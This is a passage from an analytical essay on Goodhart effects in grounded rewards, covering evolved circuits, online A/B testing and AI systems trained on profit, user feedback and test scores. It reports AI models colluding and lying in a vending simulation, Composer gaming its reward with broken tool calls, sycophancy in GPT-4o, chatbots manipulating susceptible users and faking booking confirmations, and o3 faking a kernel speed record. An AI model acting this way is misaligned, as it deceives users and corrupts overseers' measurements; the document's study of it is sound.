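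It's also possible that much of this was mismeasurement, with no Goodhart effect. Of the 36 compounds in the corrected count, 30 came from the initial recipes based on the literature, so the search over recipes had put little pressure on the metric. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one compound that Leeman and colleagues found convincing in every respect except novelty, was among those the A-Lab had optimised most successfully, raising the yield by about 70%. In that case the metric and the quality of the product improved together. The argument for an extremal effect therefore depends on how the researchers chose the targets.

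### Circuits that received a signal instead of generating one

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. Layzell connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm on a PC wired them in different ways, scored each circuit, and bred the next generation from the best.

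The score depended on 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds:

fitness = a + k·(f_min / f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here, a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, and k is a constant. A steady signal makes the ratio f_min / f_max equal to 1, and a signal at the target frequency maximizes the last bracket. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was only noise, because transistors wired at random almost never oscillate and the search needed a starting point.

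Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had become amplifiers, and seem to have been amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial.

A 25 kHz signal completes only 50 cycles in 2 milliseconds. A signal that wandered over a longer period could look steady for that long, and the formula did not take its source into account. Layzell had set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude one outside source, hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply, but the computers' signals were above the threshold.

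This is best described as a causal effect, because the wiring changed the measured frequency without generating an oscillation. It can also be read as extremal, because a steady output for 2 milliseconds is good evidence of an oscillator among circuits that an engineer would design, but the algorithm tried wirings far outside that range. Running the circuits again in a room shielded from radio waves would help separate the two explanations. The effect is not adversarial, because the computers had no objective and the circuits did not alter the measuring equipment.

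Even real oscillators could depend on conditions that nobody had specified. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing a typical oscillator's transistors with nominally identical parts changed its frequency by as much as 30%. These failures are closer to a change of regime, because a high score predicted good performance only under the conditions in which the circuit had evolved.

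More recent systems have produced similar surprises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from researchers across machine learning. In one, algorithms bypassed human oversight in physical manipulation tasks. We can't tell from a collection of anecdotes how common such behaviour is.

### What the checks caught and how long they took

Setting up and scoring an evolved circuit took about 8 milliseconds. If someone needs a minute to examine a circuit with an oscilloscope, the algorithm could score about 7,500 others in that time. Checking only the winners is practical, and it was enough to identify the radios, but it can't guide the search, and a run may have spent many generations improving a receiver before anyone checks.

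In earlier experiments, Layzell also found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because they had been using it as an electrical path to ground. Tests with the oscilloscope connected would not have revealed this dependence.

Checking the A-Lab's compounds took much longer than making them. The preprint of the critique appeared 40 days after the original paper, more than twice the length of the run. The correction came after 782 days. At the A-Lab's pace, an agent rewarded on the uncorrected score could have tried another 16,000 recipes by then. Much of that delay came from academic publishing, but specialists still had to judge the fits one by one. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people must analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

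The choice of second measurement also matters. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition of any supposedly new material, which would show, for example, whether calcium had really entered a compound. But this would not have exposed the error in Mg₃NiO₄, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some metals that look nearly alike to X-rays. X-ray diffraction is more reliable from a single crystal than from a powder, but the crystal has to be grown first. The closest thing to an independent replication is work by another group, cited by Leeman and colleagues, which determined the structure of one compound of barium, sodium, tantalum and vanadium and found that it differed from the predicted one.

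The A-Lab's researchers have since published an analysis method that sends ambiguous diffraction results to a human expert, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). This should save specialists a lot of time when the software has two plausible candidates. It helps less when the right compound is missing from the software's library, because all 100 runs of a neural network can then agree on the wrong one.

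## Revenue and profit as measures of business success

Profit and sales are also on Silver and Sutton's list of signals that could reward an agent, and online companies have optimised them for years. They usually do this with A/B tests, in which they show a changed version of a product to one random group of users and the existing version to another. Because the groups differ only by chance, a company can be fairly sure that the change caused any clear difference in revenue. But a change that raises revenue may still be bad for the business.

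### Worse search results that earned more money

In an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a success.

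Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more adverts, because the adverts, though no better than before, were now more relevant than the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

They found a better metric by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

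queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a spell of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only the other two factors can change. More sessions per user suggests that people were satisfied and came back, whereas more queries per session often means that they were struggling. Suppose poor results cut sessions by 5% and raise queries per session by 16%. Total queries then rise by about 10%, since 0.95 × 1.16 ≈ 1.10, even though users have begun to drift away. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the score by which it judges experiments. (Fewer queries per session is not a safe target either, because people also stop searching when they give up.)

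This is a causal Goodhart effect, because the bug raised queries and revenue by making the search engine worse. It wasn't adversarial, since nobody had planned it. But an agent that controlled the search results and was rewarded for revenue per user would have had no reason to fix the bug.

A large rise in revenue can reflect a real improvement. Kohavi's later book with the same main title, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for advert titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The rise set off an alert meant to catch errors such as double billing, and revenue alone could not have distinguished the better layout from such an error. But the gain was real, and Microsoft replicated it several times without finding significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

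Companies don't always notice the difference quickly. Linden (2012) recalls that at Amazon, pop-up adverts won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were reducing customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

### How Google measured learned avoidance of adverts

Google's search adverts team wanted to measure a delayed cost of this kind. People learn to ignore adverts after seeing many poor ones, which the team calls ads blindness, and become more willing to click after seeing good ones, which it calls ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a longer A/B test does not solve the problem. If one group sees more adverts for three months, its clicks will differ from the other group's partly because it has more adverts to click on and partly because its habits have changed.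 The direct effect of having more adverts is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the site, so a small change in habits is hard to detect.

They solved this by showing both groups the same adverts after the experiment ended. Any difference in clicks during this later period must come from what users learned earlier. This method takes months to give an answer, so they also drew a new group each day from a large pool of users who normally saw the standard adverts. That day, the new group and the long-term group saw the same experimental version, but only the long-term group had had time to get used to it.

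The team tracked 10 changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If h is the eventual change and α is the speed of learning, the change after t days is

u(t) = h·(1 − e^(−αt))

This can reverse a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra adverts raise revenue by 5% at once, but willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, with α equal to 1/60 per day. After two weeks, willingness to click has fallen by only 1.7%, so revenue is still up about 3% and the change looks like a success. The gain disappears after about 54 days. In the long run, revenue is 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its old level, a loss of 3.4%.

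Google found strong learning effects on smartphones and responded by cutting the number of adverts in its mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They concede that short tests might support the idea that "more ads equals more money", but call the idea misguided in the long term. Google had also changed its advert auction in 2011 to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking.

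Waiting three months for every decision would be impractical, so the team built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available sooner. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main driver of this effect is the quality of the adverts people have already seen or clicked, judged by their relevance and the pages they lead to. Such a model is a surrogate endpoint, like blood sugar in a diabetes trial, and its validation is similarly narrow. The team had few data points because each long-term study supplied only one, and changes to the look of the page were much harder to model than changes to the choice of adverts.

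Even three months may be too short for some products. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners who heard more adverts listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to still be listening by the end. The effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have found.

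### Adding up the successful features

Companies also judge product teams by adding up the gains measured in A/B tests of everything a team has launched. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the bias in such totals at Airbnb. The bias is another example of the regressional effect, because launching only the features that pass a test selects on a noisy metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), citing Lee and Shen, explains that the features' true effects are likely to be smaller than the measured ones.

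A standard result for the normal distribution gives the size of the bias. Let a be a feature's true effect and σ the standard error of its test, and suppose the company launches it only if the measured effect is above b. On average, each feature tested then inflates the total by

σ·φ((b − a)/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. This is always positive, so the errors never cancel out, however many features the company tests.

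Suppose a team tests 100 features that would each raise revenue by 0.2%. The standard error is also 0.2%, and the company launches any feature whose measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 17 features pass. Together they add 3.4% to revenue, but their measured effects add up to 8.4%. A second team has equally good features, but its tests have twice the standard error. Only about 7 of its features pass, and they add 1.4% to revenue, but their measured effects add up to 6.9%. The company would think the teams had done almost equally well, although the first team added more than twice as much revenue as the second.

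In this example, every launched feature was still worth launching. The harm comes from later relying on the totals. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, finds that these totals can significantly overstate what product groups achieve and distort how a company divides its resources among them.

Statisticians can correct much of this bias. Lee and Shen's method estimates the combined effect of many experiments. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method used at Meta that also corrects each experiment separately. It multiplies the measured effect by

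v/(v + σ²)

where v describes how much true effects typically vary. The noisier the test, the smaller this factor. In the fitness-plan example, it would be one half. Mudd and colleagues also let v grow with the size of the measured effect, so that their method barely changes very large results. Their formula would probably have left Bing's 30% rise in revenue almost untouched. That rise was not a statistical error, and a better estimate of it would not have revealed that users were unhappy.

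Published success stories seem to have the same bias. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four popular design ideas, including rounded buttons and faster pages, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. Every effect was much smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Some of the ideas may work better in other settings, but the researchers think it more likely that many of the original tests were too small.

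Even these experiments were too small to measure effects on revenue per user or purchase rates in a practical amount of time, so the researchers used quicker measures such as clicks and items added to a basket. Companies therefore turn to metrics further removed from profit because of noise. Clicks are easier to measure than this month's revenue, which is easier to measure than the value of a customer over many years, but with each easier metric, more changes like the Bing bug can look successful.

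### AI agents told to make a profit

An AI agent that runs a whole business has many more ways to raise profit than a test of button shapes offers. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, studies this with Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business run by a language model. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the model manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

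*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an outside summary, gives more of the rules. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers by searching the internet and negotiates with them by email, and some quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day. Customers may want refunds. The prompt stresses maximising profit and tells the model to act without waiting for user input. The score is the final bank balance.

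Andon Labs has also made models compete, and in a round it reported in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

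Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5 joined price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. A comparison between different models can't support the article's claim that Opus 5 won only by lying and breaking deals, because it can't separate the effects of dishonesty from those of better stock control. To separate them, Andon Labs would need to run the same model with and without an enforced rule against lying. Dishonesty also doesn't guarantee a high score. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed.

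The number of broken agreements is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose three machines each buy a drink for $1 and agree to sell it for $3, and 300 customers divide equally among them. Each machine makes a profit of $200. If one secretly charges $2.90 and attracts all the customers, it makes $570 and its rivals make nothing, but the customers save $30 in total. The original agreement harmed the customers and breaking it helped them a little, whereas lying to a supplier has no such benefit for anyone else.

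As far as the published accounts show, nobody had trained these models on the vending machine's profits. They were told to make money and looked for ways to do it, so their conduct is evidence of what a capable model will try when told to maximise profit, but only indirect evidence of what it would learn from a profit reward. The shop is also simulated, so no real customer overpays and no competition authority investigates, and a model that takes the exercise for a game may treat bluffing as part of the play. Because the simulation ends on a fixed date, a supplier's trust adds nothing to the score on the last day, whereas a real shop usually has to deal with the same suppliers the following year.

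Real shops could provide better evidence. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that Andon Labs had installed at AI companies and similar firms. AI agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers can send the agents requests. Deception would affect real people, who could complain or stop buying.

### Training on what an audience chooses

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a commercial measure of success. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each one, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who gave their thoughts and picked the version they preferred.

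El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a variation they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought. They applied both methods to two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They then matched each trained model against its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The results for text feedback were as follows.

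| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Content counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation of the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
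| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of content, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less false under both methods.

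The abstract overstates the results. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the margin by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in purchases. It also comes from the simpler training method, while the 14.0% comes from text feedback. The 14.0% is a relative rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across 1,024 test products, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, because the number containing disinformation almost tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49.

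It is also unclear how much the deception helped. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57% in relative terms, but its win rate was only 0.08 points above 50%. GPT-4o detected no deception in most of the winning pitches in every condition. Perhaps training on popularity mainly teaches a model to write with more confidence and detail, and some of the details are false.

The audience was simulated too, and a model can learn to please a simulated reader in ways that don't work on people. El and Zou tested this in one case by showing people pairs of sales pitches from Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive, though participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy and didn't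 spend any money. Some companies have trained deployed models on the reactions of real users, which removes this doubt about the audience.

### Who loses when profit rises

The Bing bug and a dishonest sales pitch can both raise revenue, but they are different kinds of failure. The bug was bad for Microsoft. Revenue during the experiment was a poor measure of the value of the business, and an owner who knew and cared about the long-term effects would have wanted the bug fixed. Deceiving customers may also be bad for a company if they find out, but if they never do, the owner gets richer at their expense.

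Suppose a false claim about a battery earns a shop $1,200 in extra profit this month and costs its customers $3,000. If angry customers then stay away and the shop loses $2,000 over the next year, the owner ends up $800 worse off, which would show up if profit were measured over a year instead of a month. But if customers blame bad luck when the battery fails, the owner keeps the $1,200, and the false claim still increases profit when measured over the longer period.

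Whether the undetected lie is a Goodhart effect depends on what the people who set the reward want. If they care only about the owner's wealth, profit measures their goal correctly and the lie is not a Goodhart effect, though economists would call the customers' loss a market failure. If they also want the shop to treat customers fairly, as most people who deploy an AI agent presumably do, the lie is a causal Goodhart effect.

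Google's methods can help detect harm to the business, because its users' habits eventually affected its own revenue. They would not detect harm to people who never become customers, such as voters who read a false post that someone shared. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears this harm, and that a company may have to pay for it only if a court finds it liable. A fine deters a company only if it is large enough and the chance of being caught is high enough. With a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine, the expected cost of the battery claim is $500, well below the $1,200 it earns. An agent rewarded on profit after fines would then gain by telling the lie, and would gain more by making it harder to detect.

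## User reactions as a reward for deployed models

Companies can avoid the doubts about simulated customers by training a model on the reactions of its real users. Users react after an answer has helped or failed to help them, so their reactions are grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense. The reactions are also nearly free to collect, and a popular product generates enormous numbers of them.

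### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which can read files, run commands and rewrite a programmer's code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' responses. Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate.

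Cursor serves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users and records how they respond. It turns billions of tokens (fragments of text and code) from these interactions into rewards, then trains the model to increase those rewards. Cursor tests the new version to check that nothing has got worse before deploying it. The cycle takes about five hours.

The speed helps because the data then come from the same model the company is training, or very nearly. Jackson and colleagues say that a model trained on an older version's data would be more likely to overdo some behaviour that has stopped being useful. The rewards are noisy, so each cycle also needs a large batch.

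In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are also modest. If the 3.13% is a relative change and 10% of answers had drawn a dissatisfied reply before, about 9.7% would afterwards. Kept edits are an imperfect metric too, because a programmer may keep bad code that she hasn't read closely.

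### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer was penalized for failing a hard task but not for sending an invalid call. Training makes a penalized response less likely, which makes other responses more likely, so Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed.

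Suppose Composer gets 100 tasks, earning 1 point for each of its 80 successes and losing 1 point for each of its 20 failures. Its average reward is 0.6. If it instead sends a broken call on each of the 20 tasks it would fail, Cursor discards those tasks and the average reward rises to 1, although users get no more working code. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

In the other, less obvious failure, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it lost reward for bad ones, but it risked nothing by asking a question. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised Composer for asking too many. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less, so Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. The post does not give the new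 formula.

The broken calls are a causal Goodhart effect, because they raised the average reward by removing failures from the record. They also count as adversarial under the rule for sorting cases, because they interfered with the measurement, even if the gaming was unintentional. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026), a commentary on the post, suggests that Composer simply learned whatever behavior reduced its reward least.

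The needless questions look like an extremal Goodhart effect. As with the minutes of exercise, a few questions help but too many get in the way, and the reward reflected only the benefit. Asking them did not tamper with the record, so the effect is adversarial only if Composer is thought of as having aims of its own.

### Are real users less forgiving?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product, because any step between the user's response and the reward may contain a loophole. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. When a model hacks a simulated test, the test just records a higher score, while real users with work to finish are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

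This works only if users notice the failure and dislike it, and if their displeasure reaches the reward. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown it. The reward kept favouring the questions until employees noticed the fall in editing and stepped in. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, in which case there would be no proxy gap to exploit.

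Programming is a favourable case because bad code often fails soon and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours between messages. Feedback will then be rarer, though users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, similarly argues that training directly on user feedback leads to less reward hacking than training on a reward model (a second model that predicts the reward). In live tests, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for the reward model. But watch time is itself a user behaviour, so these results don't show whether people were glad to have watched for longer.

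### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

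OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This is the company's early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, it can't say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

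The offline tests looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

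The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

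This partly supports Cursor's argument, because feedback from the full user base helped expose the problem within days. But the ratings had helped cause it, and the A/B test results had favored the release. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also describes users who noticed a chatbot's flattery and from then on used it only for practical tasks. If such users stop rating conversations, the remaining ratings will come from people who mind flattery less, and the next round of training will look more popular than it is.

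Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on imperfect human preferences can favour agreement over accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks fully open models through every stage of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before feedback training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and then from example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early finding of sycophancy before any feedback training did not replicate on OpenAI's models. These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, since a model may acquire the tendency early and ratings may then strengthen it.

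### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user reactions better, because the models differed only in the weight their training gave to predicted reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, which happens for about one reply in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

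| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users tend to send a heart at the end of a good conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting or several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a causal Goodhart effect, since ending a conversation doesn't make it good.

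The goodbyes added few hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the version with the highest weight produced about 2,080 extra goodbyes and 28 extra hearts. If each goodbye only doubled the usual chance of a heart, the goodbyes account for about 2 of the 28. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues consider the main change.

People may really have preferred the cheerful version. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, and Silver and Sutton would ask why those judgements should overrule the users'. One answer is that the heart predictor was poor at telling true statements from false ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when users had stated a false belief.

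Another Meta team, working on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against training directly on such signals (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They found that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward had the opposite bias, towards questions. Whether a reward produces too many questions or too few seems to depend on small details of how a company records reactions.

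Live testing revealed one of this team's failures. The twelfth version of its model beat the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model for user traffic, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in a week-long A/B test. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. The test revealed the failure because they could compare the prediction with actual engagement. It would not have revealed a model that raised engagement in ways that were bad for users.

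### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Before these accounts appeared, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how extreme a model's behavior might become when it is trained to get good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings. The 2024 study used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

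In one kind of task, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see this. Admitting the error tended to bring a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them, so it learned to do that. The model also learned to play down the risks when users asked for advice about a harmful step, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

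Most real people would not reward a therapist for such advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% would. They gave that 2% backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

A simple calculation shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward good advice with 1 point and punish harmful advice with −1, while the other 2 do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 96 points, and giving everyone harmful advice earns −96. Giving each user the kind of advice they reward earns 100. If the model can tell the users apart, it can gain the extra 4 points without losing any from the other 98 users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this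 way because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it.

Two remedies gave disappointing results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety benchmarks. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped giving false confirmations and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible, and often showed none in other settings.

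The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such behaviour would be with real users. They also concede that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training with up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

Later work with people supports parts of the argument. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The advisers were given their objective rather than learning it from ratings, but the experiment shows that people can give good ratings to bad advice. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's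 susceptibility varied with how a message was framed, and that some effects lasted at least a week. The susceptible 2% may therefore be different people on different days, which would make it harder to protect them by screening users in advance.

The published evidence from live products is milder. Cursor and Meta reported evasions and premature goodbyes, and OpenAI reported sycophancy and some worrying advice. None reported a model that learned to single out vulnerable users, although a test that averages over all users could easily miss this.

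Users can also exploit the feedback loop. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can insert false information into a model's answers to all users. This is an adversarial effect in the original sense, with a human as the second party.

### When the agent changes the person who reports

Unlike a thermometer reading, a person's report of a consequence depends on what she believes happened and what she wants, as well as on what happened to her. A conversation can change her beliefs and wants.

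In the booking task, the false confirmation misleads the traveller, so her rating is honest but based on a false belief. She will learn the truth at the airport. A reward computed after the trip, or from the airline's records, would penalise the lie. The Goodhart effect here is causal, and also adversarial, because the lie influences the person who supplies the measurement.

Waiting to collect a user's rating helps less if the agent has changed what the user wants. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling talks to a chatbot that encourages him to play. At first he rates its advice −5. After a few months he is gambling again, no longer wants to stop, and rates the same advice +5. His later rating may be sincere and correctly informed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery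 that people tire of, but the gambler would still count as a success.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out the problem formally. In place of one fixed reward function, it uses a family of them,

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the agent's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ stands for the person's current preferences. The agent's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide whose preferences count, those of the man before the conversations or those of the man afterwards. If the later ones count, the agent can earn reward by changing him. If only the earlier ones count, it must go on serving wishes that he may have dropped for good reasons. The paper compares eight ways of defining what the agent should aim for, and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

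Forbidding all influence would rule out much of what people want from such a system, since a good tutor changes what a pupil enjoys and a good therapist changes what a patient wants. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on these reports twice, because user feedback would also adjust the reward function. Williams and colleagues call what their model did feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person's values. The conversations in their study were too short to produce such changes, but an agent that advises the same person for years would have far more opportunity to do so.

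## Running time and test scores as measures of software

Running time and test scores are easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see how long it takes and whether the output is right. They also don't depend on anyone's beliefs or wishes, which an agent might be able to change. Silver and Sutton include error rates in their list of grounded signals too. But these rewards can still be gamed, because a coding agent usually works on the same machine as the timer and the tests and can sometimes read or rewrite them.

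### Two false speed records

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks models to write a fast kernel, which is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). A scorer times the kernel and compares its output with a correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a submission from OpenAI's model o3 that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it. The submission also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. The main processor hands a job to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so the timer recorded only the handover, which took almost no time.

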